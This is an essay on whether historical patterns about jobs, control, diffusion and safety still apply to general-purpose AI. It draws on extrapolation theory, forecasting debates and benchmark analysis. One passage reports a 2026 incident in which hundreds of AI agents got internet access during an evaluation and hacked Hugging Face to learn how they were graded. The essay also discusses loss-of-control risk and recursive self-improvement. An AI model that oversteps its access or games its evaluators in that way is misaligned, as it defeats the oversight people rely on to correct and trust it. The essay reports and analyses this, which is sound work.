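# When patterns from earlier technologies stop applying to general-purpose AI

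## Arguments from earlier technology, and how general-purpose AI differs

People often predict the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) from the history of other machines. Two common arguments are that AI will create new jobs because automation always has, and that people will control AI because they have always controlled their tools. People now publicly question whether such reasoning still works. For example, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an interview from October, starts from the possibility that AI will change society so completely that comparisons with past technologies fail.

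Both arguments have the same form: a pattern held for earlier technologies, AI is a technology, so the pattern will hold for AI. Most sensible forecasting works like this, but the fact that AI is a technology gives the forecast little support by itself. The pattern held because certain things were true of the earlier machines and the people around them, so the forecast is only as good as the case for thinking those things are also true of AI. A *regularity* is a pattern that has held across many earlier technologies, such as new jobs appearing after automation. An *enabling condition* is a fact about the world without which the regularity would not have held.

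Cash machines show how earlier technology differs from general-purpose AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a keynote to a machine-learning conference, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) gives the usual account. Cash machines made it affordable for banks to open many regional branches, the branches still needed human tellers for whatever the machines could not do, and employment grew. Employment grew under at least two conditions. Customers wanted more branches once branches became cheap, and a cash machine could do only part of a teller's job. If the machines could also have opened accounts and sorted out disputed payments, cheaper branches would have meant more machines. The history of the cash machine is no guide to that case because no bank had such a machine.

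The argument about tools works the same way. Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the near future to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. Crane operators stay in control partly because a crane does nothing after its operator leaves.

None of this makes the argument from history a bad one. People who announced exceptions to it have often been wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be all but extinct in five years, and as Narayanan points out, radiology employment has grown since. The useful question is which conditions AI removes and which it leaves standing, and the answer need not be the same for each regularity. Six of them matter most:

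- new work: when machines take over some tasks, other tasks appear for people to do;
- paid work and steady growth: economies have grown at a fairly even pace, and workers have gone on earning a large part of the income;
- slow diffusion: a technology takes decades to pass from invention into regular use, along with the changes in organizations that this needs;
- control: tools have stayed under the direction of the people who use them;
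- safety by trial and error: engineers have made machines safe by learning from accidents;
- regulation by use: much safety law depends on the use for which a maker sells a product.

### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through the whole economy and prompts further inventions. General-purpose AI means an AI system that can do tasks in many domains without being rebuilt for each. The two terms sound alike, and treating them as interchangeable causes much confusion.

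Electricity spread everywhere, but it did useful work only through devices such as lamps, motors and X-ray tubes, and people had to design and operate each one. A large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own, can translate a contract and then write a computer program with no engineering in between. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) describes how one of its co-authors, a doctor, and growing numbers of his colleagues ask a language model to check treatment plans for red flags. They started doing this mostly without their institutions' involvement. To use the older kind of medical AI, a tool built to predict one illness, an institution had to buy it, have technicians install it and train the staff.

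One computer can run any program, but for most of the history of computing a programmer had to write each one. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, describes the advances beyond that point as a "ladder of generality". Each rung builds on the ones below it and reduces the effort it takes to get a computer to do a new task, so people can get more tasks done with the same effort. On a low rung, the programmer has to work out the logic of every task. With machine learning, the programmer only has to collect examples from which the computer learns. With a large language model, building a translation application becomes almost trivial, and users can often get a new task done by describing it.

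Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be at the top of such a ladder. It is defined as AI that can do all the economically valuable work people do. It would do everything "out of the box", so nobody would need to develop applications any more. The definition has a known weakness, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes. Once machines do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move on to others, so the list of economically valuable work keeps changing while developers are automating it.

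Narayanan and Kapoor do not think progress up the ladder of generality will be smooth. The effort needed to get computers to do new tasks has fallen sharply in translation and in games, where AlphaZero taught itself chess to a superhuman level in hours from little more than the rules. It has not fallen in the same way where mistakes have serious consequences and simulations are poor. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took over two decades. A general model is also not a finished product. The systems that choose posts for social media feeds run on increasingly general models but may still need around a million lines of other code.

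The AI Futures Project responds to the driving example by pointing out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the two decades reflect how much data those particular systems needed, and that there is no reason to expect future systems to need as much. This addresses about half of the argument. Faster learning would shorten training, but Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the delay on safety, which limited how far each round of real driving could expand on the last. A system that learns quickly would still have to be shown to be safe on real roads.

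### Generality, agency, copyability and speed

Generality is only one of the ways AI differs from older machines, and people on both sides tend to conflate it with three others, though an AI could have some of them without the rest. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement of November 2025 by Narayanan, Kapoor and three forecasters from the AI Futures Project, includes all four in its definition of "strong AGI". It describes "humans in the cloud", systems that learn and generalize, operate autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, only faster and cheaper.

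Generality is the range of tasks that one system can do. Agency is the degree to which a system acts as an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps of its own choosing. A chatbot that answers a question on any subject and then waits for the next one has a lot of generality and hardly any agency. Copyability is the ease with which a company can run more of the same system. A bank that wants another teller has to find and train one, whereas a company with a trained model can start another copy with the same skills and the same faults. Compute, the computing capacity needed to train or run AI systems, limits how many copies the company can run. Speed is how fast the system works compared with a person.

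Ordinary software has been copyable and fast for decades, and the old patterns have continued to hold. This suggests that those two properties alone don't do much to disrupt the patterns, at least those about jobs. They can still do damage elsewhere. Automated high-frequency trading programs, which could do very little else, probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading.

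Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe a 2026 incident in which hundreds of agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how the evaluators were grading them. The incident combined agency with copying. A single chatbot that had the same knowledge but only answered questions would have posed a different and much smaller problem.

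One property of general-purpose AI may therefore undermine a condition that an earlier pattern depended on, while the other properties leave it intact. Only generality undermines regulation by use, because the maker of a model that can attempt any task in text has no single purpose to declare, even if the model is slow and never acts without a prompt. Agency threatens control far more than the other properties do. Copyability affects wages because a worker's pay depends partly on how hard it is to find another worker. Speed does not change conditions outside the machine. Narayanan notes that clinical trials of new treatments often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of participants, and a system that designs a drug in a minute does not change how long doctors must watch the patients.

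Present systems also don't have all of these properties in full. Narayanan claims that, for now, limited reliability means an agent can have only two of three features: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings and working automatically. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, which a business can plan around, or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which makes it close to useless. When Narayanan's team measured reliability separately, they found it had risen by only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy rose sharply. If that is right, some of the old conditions hold in high-stakes work partly because agents are still unreliable. Developers are trying hard to make agents more reliable, so current unreliability is a weaker basis for a long-range forecast than the length of a clinical trial.

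### Normal or abnormal

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI is a tool which people can and should keep under control, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still have major effects. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people take up the products, and organizations and laws then change around them, and each stage limits how fast this can happen. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter of the same name, they add that benefits and risks arise when someone deploys AI, which gives institutions many chances to shape the outcome. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the AI, so a system cannot escape them by improving its own design. They regard all this as close to a tautology, but they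 admit that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

AI self-improvement is central to the reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. In 2025, the group expected a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to end in systems so capable that arguments about what AI cannot do would become irrelevant. It disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits and that people can rely on controlling AI without first giving it the right aims. The group does not expect a sudden jump, though continuous progress can still become very fast. Its argument does not require the whole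 economy to adopt AI quickly, because it mainly concerns three users: the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. The companies face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, and the group thinks they could later use superintelligent AI to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson contrasted AI with older technology by saying that cars changed the world but did not transform themselves into fighter jets.

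Both camps think the lessons of history hold only under certain conditions. In their joint statement in Asterisk, they agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful. The camps disagree about whether the conditions for relying on history will soon stop holding. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory, because building it would require a long feedback loop with the real world. The forecasters think automated AI research could produce it much faster.

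Both camps shifted their views in 2026, but neither abandoned its thesis. In the joint statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had given median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively, somewhat later than their estimates when *AI 2027* came out. By August 2026 this trend had reversed, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead reported in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had moved slightly earlier and their evidence had improved. In November, according to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gave an above 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The AI researcher Ege Erdil, on the other side of that conversation, still put the chance at about 20%.

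Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded more about AI self-improvement itself than about its consequences. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it. In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan called it achievable in the lab, but he said that the term covers everything from automated tinkering to replacing the world's AI researchers, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. *At a glance*, the index to their essays, also lists an August 2026 piece on two early case studies, which found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research.

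Kapoor and Narayanan's plainest concessions are about safety. In September 2026 they wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, which affects the original essay's premise that the risks lie mainly in deployment. Kapoor and Narayanan still think these incidents support their view that dangerous behavior will show itself early, since the agents were bad at covering their tracks and became notorious while still far from causing serious harm. This is evidence for that view, but it comes from cybersecurity, where they acknowledge that AI had already improved faster than they expected.

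## How to tell whether a past pattern carries over

Anyone who uses past patterns to forecast AI needs to know whether the conditions behind those patterns still hold. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have worked on the general problem for decades, mostly in studies of drugs, villages and inflation. They call it extrapolation, which means applying what is learned from one set of cases to a case outside that set.

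### Why a good record is not enough

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that any record of past cases fits more than one rule. He made up the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. If that date is still ahead, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The rules "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well, but under the second rule an emerald first examined after that date will be blue. Goodman thought people choose "green" because they have used it in forecasts so many times before, which he called entrenchment.

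The problem with "grue" also comes up with ordinary words. "Automation leads to new jobs" and "automation leads to new jobs when the machines can do only part of the work" both fit the same two centuries of history. They differ only for machines that can do all of the work, and no past case includes such machines. Both rules use familiar words, so entrenchment doesn't favor either one, and the reason for choosing between them has to come from outside the historical record.

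A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event from its *base rate*, the share of past cases in which it happened. The base rate depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases the forecaster counts, and any case belongs to many classes. For example, a 50-year-old runner who smokes belongs to two groups with different death rates. Advanced AI belongs with labor-saving machines, but a forecaster could also class it with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the species already there.

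The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every main theory of what probability is, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by switching theories. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A bank can check whether about 5% of the loans it rated at 5% risk went bad, but nobody can check a forecast about the first AGI this way.

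### Regularities that ended

Until about 1800, when a society learned to produce more food, its population usually grew until most people were roughly as poor as before. This was one of the longest-lasting patterns in history, and Thomas Malthus explained it shortly before it ended, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that a population with plenty of food could double every 25 years, while food production could at best rise by a constant amount over the same period, so hunger, disease and late marriage would keep bringing the population back to what the food supply could support.

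The population of England and Wales grew from about 9 million in 1801 to more than 32 million in 1901, and wages bought more at the end of the century than at the beginning. The world now has about eight times as many people as in 1800, with an average income more than ten times as high.

The pattern Malthus described depended on two conditions. Output had to grow more slowly than population could, and people had to respond to better times by raising more children. Industrial technology removed the first condition, and falling birth rates in richer countries later removed the second. Malthus had a sensible account of the mechanism and a very long record behind it, but he wrongly treated the conditions as permanent. Anyone in 1798 who predicted lasting growth for everyone would have had hardly any precedent to cite.

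A pattern can also end because people change their behavior once someone tries to exploit it. The standard example is the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Economists' forecasting models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) explained how that policy could fail even if the pattern was real.

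In his model, a firm sees the price of its own product rise but cannot tell at once whether customers want more of that product or whether all prices are rising. It guesses that the answer is a bit of both, and produces more. Across the whole economy this gives

output = normal output + c × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where c measures how strongly firms respond. As long as expected inflation stays the same, a researcher who plots output against inflation finds a steady relation. If the government then raises inflation permanently, firms come to expect the higher rate, the difference in the brackets averages zero and output goes back to normal. The pattern's enabling condition was that people did not expect the extra inflation, and the policy itself removed it.

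The errors can be large. Lucas also analyzed investment tax credits and found that one firms expect to be brief could have about seven times the effect of one they expect to last, because firms hurry to invest before it ends. With more realistic assumptions, the ratio was still about 4.5.

Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast the next few quarters well, but he argued that this success was no evidence of what would happen under a new policy. Similarly, if employment follows the old pattern for the first few years after a new kind of machine arrives, while the machine still does only part of the work, those years are weak evidence of what will happen once it can do the rest. But changed behavior doesn't explain every broken pattern. Keynesian economists tested Lucas's explanation against the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together, and argued that the rise had mostly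 other causes.

Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, has an example closer to automation. A government irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first it helped everyone, including villagers who lived on wages. But landowners now had to clear one crop quickly to plant the next, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire field hands. Wages suffered, and so did the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that wealthy farmers had used to secure workers. More farming had meant more paid work in the village, but this stopped being true once the second crop gave landowners a reason to prefer machines.

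### Comparing mechanisms

The default way to extrapolate, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that what held in the cases already studied will hold in the new one unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they have few reasons to doubt it.

The obvious improvement is to check that the same mechanism is at work in both the original case and the target. Steel called the problem with this the extrapolator's circle. People extrapolate because they cannot study the target directly, and if they knew enough about it to be sure that it worked the same way, they would not need to extrapolate. His solution is *comparative process tracing*, in which the researcher breaks the process into stages and compares only those where a difference is likely and would matter.

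Researchers faced this question with aflatoxins, poisons produced by molds that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. They could not ethically test the poisons on people, so they compared how rats, mice and humans process them. The first phase was similar in all three species. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing every step from poison to tumor in a person.

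The circle is harder to escape with advanced AI because it does not exist yet, whereas the toxicologists could study human cells in a dish. The closest substitute is to watch present AI systems and the organizations that use them, at the stages where a difference from earlier technologies would matter most. For jobs, one thing to check is whether displaced workers can move to tasks that the machine does badly.

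Social mechanisms are also harder to identify than liver enzymes, and less stable. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, an essay that began as a 2008 conference paper, calls Steel's account of extrapolation the best so far but suggests that people can sometimes extrapolate without tracing a process.

A past pattern may not carry over even when the mechanism is shared. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, compares two nutrition programs. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a program covering a rural population of about 9 million taught pregnant mothers about nutrition and supplied food for their children. Malnutrition fell, and this and other nutrition programs accounted for at least half of the fall. Bangladesh copied the program. After six years, areas with the program had as much malnutrition as areas without it, even though caregivers in the program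 areas knew more about caring for children.

Two things had gone wrong. Families often replaced the child's usual share of food with the supplied food and gave that share to someone else. Also, men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in many households a mother-in-law ran the kitchen, so the program had taught mothers who did not decide what their children ate. Cartwright thinks the same principle probably held in both places, that children do better when they get extra food and the person who controls the food knows about nutrition and puts the child first. The mothers in Tamil Nadu fitted that description, but many in Bangladesh did not.

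Cartwright expresses the general point with an equation, Y = a + bX + W, where Y is the outcome, X is the policy and W covers other causes that act separately. An experiment measures the average of b, the strength of the policy's effect. That strength depends on everything else the policy needs in order to work, and these supporting factors vary from place to place. The result carries over when the new place has the same mix of them. She argues that induction requires stable principles, which in turn need a stable underlying structure. In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017), Deaton and Cartwright accordingly urge researchers to find out "why things work" as well as what works.

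In medicine, too, a past pattern can fail to carry over when conditions change. *When randomization is not enough*, an article on conflicting trials of beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, argues that a drug can have a stable capacity that has an effect only under the right conditions. Antibiotics, for example, cure infections only if the bacteria are susceptible, so a doctor who has cured every susceptible infection has learned very little about how the drugs will work on a resistant one.

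The Bangladesh case suggests a worry about automation. In every earlier wave, the new machines did only part of the work. If that is why new jobs appeared, the pattern won't carry over to a machine that does all of it.

Cartwright's argument also implies that things that look very different can be the same in the respect that matters, which people who emphasize how new AI is tend to miss. Galileo studied gravity with balls rolling down slopes, and a century later Leonhard Euler could put the same constant into formulas for cannonballs. An AI system looks nothing like a power loom, but if a pattern depends on something the two have in common, such as customers who spend what they save on other things, the loom is good evidence about AI.

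Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) treat the problem mathematically in *External Validity*. They study *transportability*, which concerns when a researcher may take an effect measured by experiments in one population and apply it to another where only observation is possible. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) describes the task as deciding "whether commonalities override differences". Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most writing on the subject lists things that might go wrong and seldom states the conditions under which a transfer would be right. Researchers, they write, prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Pearl and Bareinboim instead draw a diagram of what causes what, mark every place where the two populations might differ, and apply fixed rules to find out whether the effect in the new population can be calculated.

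The answer depends on where the difference lies. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) pictures three cases:

- The populations differ in age. If a treatment helps 60% of young people and 20% of old people, it helps 40% of a population that is half young and 30% of one that is a quarter young. The researcher only has to reweight.
- The populations have the same ages but differ in how some indicator of age, such as language skill, relates to it. The effect carries over unchanged, because the indicator plays no part in producing it.
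- The populations differ in how the treatment affects an intermediate step. The researcher has to observe that step in the new population and recalculate.

Reweighting can't estimate a rate for a group that is missing from the data. For example, a study that included no old people gives no success rate for them. This limit matters for AI because, if every past technology left most tasks to people, the record contains no rate for technologies that don't.

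### A worked example

If a pattern has held in k of n known cases, the estimated chance that it will hold next time is (k+1)/(n+2) under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. For a pattern that has held in all ten known cases, that is 11/12, or about 92%.

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, the true success rate, p, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. After ten successes in ten cases, the probability of each value is proportional to p¹⁰, so high values are more likely. The average value of p is then the integral of p¹¹ divided by the integral of p¹⁰, both from 0 to 1, which is (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12.

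Predicting a new case from a past pattern assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones. Laplace knew this, and after using his rule of succession to calculate from past sunrises the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, he added that someone who understood what produces day and night would be far more confident.

Now suppose that a condition, C, was present in all ten cases and is absent from the new one. Let q be the chance that the pattern needed C in the past. Let s be the chance that the pattern survives anyway if it did need C, because something else takes C's place. Then

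chance that the pattern holds = (1 − q) × 11/12 + q × s

With q at 50% and s at 30%, the result is 0.458 + 0.150, or about 61%. The table shows how the result changes with each guess.

| Chance that the pattern needed C | 10% chance it survives without C | 30% chance | 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 79% | 85% |
| 50% | 51% | 61% | 76% |
| 80% | 26% | 42% | 66% |

More cases of the old kind would barely change the final answer. If the pattern had held 100 times out of 100, Laplace's rule would give 99%, but the final answer would rise only from 61% to about 65%, and further cases would not raise it above that. The ten cases also provide no evidence about q, because they all had C, so ten successes were just as likely whether or not the pattern needed C.

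One past case without C is far more informative than another case with it. If the pattern held in that case, the chance that C was needed drops from 50% to about 25%, because the pattern had a 92% chance of holding if C was unnecessary and only a 30% chance if C was needed. The forecast then rises to 77%. If the pattern failed, the forecast falls to 36%. A historian who wants to know about AI should therefore spend less time collecting examples of new jobs after automation and more time looking for the rare cases in which the usual conditions were missing.

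The 50% and the 30% are guesses, and the arithmetic does not make them more accurate, but it does show which guesses are worth arguing about.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Forecasters have argued for years about how much weight the 92% deserves. In 1993, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished between an inside view, based on the details of the case, and an outside view, based on how similar cases turned out, ignoring most of the details. Kahneman's own example was a textbook that his team expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then recalled that roughly 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years, and the book ended up taking eight years.

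The economist Robin Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2008, in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Hanson pointed out that the time the world economy takes to double had dropped sharply twice, from hundreds of thousands of years among foragers to about a thousand years among farmers, and then to about 15 years with industry. A third drop of similar size would bring it down to between a week and a month. So his outside view did not predict that growth would continue at its current pace. He differed from Yudkowsky mainly because he expected the growth to come from the whole economy, while Yudkowsky feared that a single AI would improve itself and race ahead of everyone else.

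Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for problems with similar causes, such as students' estimates of when they will finish an essay. With something really new, he said, people just argue about which past cases are similar. He proposed reasoning from causes instead and accepting vaguer conclusions. Hanson's reference class is small, with only two earlier transitions. But the main attraction of Kahneman's method is that it protects forecasters from their own favorite stories, and Yudkowsky's method lacks that protection.

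In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, tried to end the argument by getting rid of the term "outside view". After studying the research on forecasting, he had recommended using the outside view much more. He came to think the phrase was doing harm because people used it for so many things, such as extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, or feeling that an idea sounded too strange. By his estimate, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He thought the good reputation of Kahneman's method was giving the other uses credibility they had not earned. Kokotajlo still likes reference classes and wants people to name the method they are using. He also credits Yudkowsky with the point that a proper reference class needs many cases and a close match, and that anything looser is only an analogy.

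One reader replied that the distinction is still useful because "outside" methods are based on patterns and "inside" methods are based on mechanisms. That seems right, and it explains why neither is enough by itself. In the worked example, the 92% comes from a pattern, while q and s come from an argument about mechanisms.

Kokotajlo also criticizes the common practice of combining an outside forecast with an inside one using weights chosen by intuition. The formula above is open to a version of this criticism, since it is also a weighted average. But q is defined as the chance that the pattern needed C, and evidence can change it.

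### Were the earlier alarms wrong?

A difference between the old cases and the new one isn't enough reason to set a precedent aside. Some difference can always be found, so if that were enough, no precedent could ever be evidence against a claim. Computers differed from looms, and people still found work after computers arrived. People who said "this time is different" about automation have a poor reputation. Three episodes are often cited as proof that they were wrong, but what people predicted in each is often less clear than is commonly assumed.

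In October 1955, a subcommittee of the US Congress held hearings on automation. The subcommittee did not forecast mass unemployment, though people often remember the hearings as an early panic. It found that business and labor both welcomed technical progress. Walter Reuther, the most prominent union witness, also welcomed it and asked for measures to help workers through the change. Most of this was a reasonable reading of what came next, so the hearings are a poor example of a failed prediction.

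In March 1964, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memo called "The Triple Revolution." They argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labor, and that the link between jobs and incomes was already breaking. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. US unemployment fell from an average of 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% by 1969, and the share of American adults with jobs rose from about 56% in 1964 to about 60% in 2024.

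The third episode began in 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations that computers could potentially take over, "perhaps" within a decade or two. The claim that 47% of jobs would disappear comes from this estimate, but they said plainly that they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. They worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to rate 702 occupations from descriptions of the skills involved. In 2016, a study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the separate tasks within each job and got 9%.

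US employment has grown since 2013, which refutes the popular version of the claim but not Frey and Osborne's. Their version is harder to evaluate. They treated creative and social skills as obstacles to automation, and language models can now do some of the work that depends on those skills.

Only one of the three, the 1964 memo, was a clear forecast of mass joblessness that failed. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists also failed. Two failures are a small sample, but the memo is instructive because its signers reasoned in the right way. They identified a condition the past pattern depended on, that production needs people, and argued that machines were removing it. They were wrong about the machines, which in 1964 could do only a small part of what workers did.

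The worked example assumed that C was absent from the new case. People have announced the end of such conditions too early before, so a careful forecaster should be less than certain that C is gone. If the chance that it is gone is only 40%, the forecast becomes 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 61%, or about 80%. Because of these past false alarms, forecasters should demand measurements from anyone who says a condition has disappeared, but they shouldn't ignore those measurements once someone has made them.

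### A four-step test

Pointing out that AI is different is too easy to count as a reason for rejecting a precedent. The following test is stricter, and it applies equally to people who rely on a precedent and people who reject it.

1. **State the pattern precisely.** "Automation creates new jobs" might mean that total employment recovers, or that the people who lost their jobs find others as good. Those are different claims with different records. The statement should also include a period, since a pattern that takes 40 years to hold is little comfort to someone who is 50.

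2. **Name the mechanism.** This means saying what produced the pattern and listing the conditions it needed, including the ones so familiar that nobody wrote them down. In the case of cash machines, it is easy to leave out that they could do only part of a teller's job. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has criticized economic models of advanced AI for hidden assumptions of this sort.

3. **Find past cases where the condition was missing.** One such case can move a forecast more than 90 ordinary ones. Horses, for which no new work appeared after engines took over the old, are the usual example. Each candidate needs its own check, because a case may differ from the present in several ways at once. If there are no cases at all, the forecast rests on theory, and the forecaster should admit it.

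4. **Measure whether AI removes the condition.** The signers of the 1964 memo failed at this step. A demonstration in a laboratory is weak evidence if the condition concerns what happens in hospitals or on roads. The measurement should also show how much of the condition is left, because a machine that can do nine-tenths of a job still leaves a tenth for someone to do.

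## How widely present AI systems generalize

People who call an AI system general may mean any of three things. *Breadth* is the range of tasks that one system can do. *Transfer* occurs when training in one domain improves performance in another, as when training on mathematics makes a model better at programming. *Quick learning* is the ability to pick up an unfamiliar task from a little experience. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, a developer could build a very broad model without any transfer by training it separately on thousands of tasks, and that model might still be useless at a new one.

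Each of the old patterns is most exposed to a different kind of generality:

| Regularity | Most exposed to | Why |
|---|---|---|
| New work | Quick learning | Displaced workers move to new tasks, so it matters how soon machines can learn those tasks too |
| Paid work and steady growth | Breadth | People keep earning as long as production needs something that machines cannot do |
| Slow diffusion | Quick learning | A system that learns a workplace's methods by itself needs less custom engineering |
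| Control | Transfer | A system can gain abilities that its developers never meant to train and did not test |
| Safety by trial and error | Transfer | One change in training can alter a system's behavior in uses where engineers thought they had fixed the problems |
| Regulation by use | Breadth | The maker of a system that does many tasks has no single purpose to declare |

Breadth alone would probably not end the pattern of new work. If a machine needed years of engineering for every new task, people could earn a living from that task during those years.

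### Breadth

Models that do well on one benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for testing models, usually do well on others, even when the subjects seem unrelated. The research organization Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

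Researchers summarize such agreement by looking for a common factor. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale every column so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they search for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. With k benchmarks the total variance is k. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation, r, the first component's share of the total would be

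share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

For 12 benchmarks, the share is 1/12, or about 8%, if they are unrelated (r = 0) and 100% if they all measure the same thing.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a public leaderboard from July 2026, using 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. At that correlation, the formula gives the first component 81% of the variance, and its actual share was 79.4%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a more varied set of 39 benchmarks, the first component accounts for only about half of the variance.

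*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the largest factor usually explains 40–60% of the variance in tests of human intelligence. The higher share for AI systems does not show that they are more uniformly able than people, because newer models tend to be better at everything. A set of models from several years would show a strong common factor for that reason alone, as would a group of children of different ages. Zhu therefore removed the part of every score that a model's release date predicts. Under factor analysis, a related method that counts only the variance the benchmarks share, this reduced the largest factor's share of that variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, the uncertainty is large, and the true fall could be zero.

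Krakauer also found that the common factor weakened as companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 and 64% among four later ones, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

A strong common factor in models' test scores is weaker evidence of breadth than it sounds. It means the same models tend to score higher than others on different tests, which could be true even if none of them did well on most tests. A task that every model fails completely adds no variance, so it doesn't affect the result.

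Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so improving it brings progress everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in the second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. These models were unusually good at working as agents and less good at vision and mathematics, which fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on.

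More recent models differ in similar ways. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index of mathematical ability but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. If the contingent explanation is right, breadth will keep growing only while companies can pay for each improvement separately.

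### Transfer

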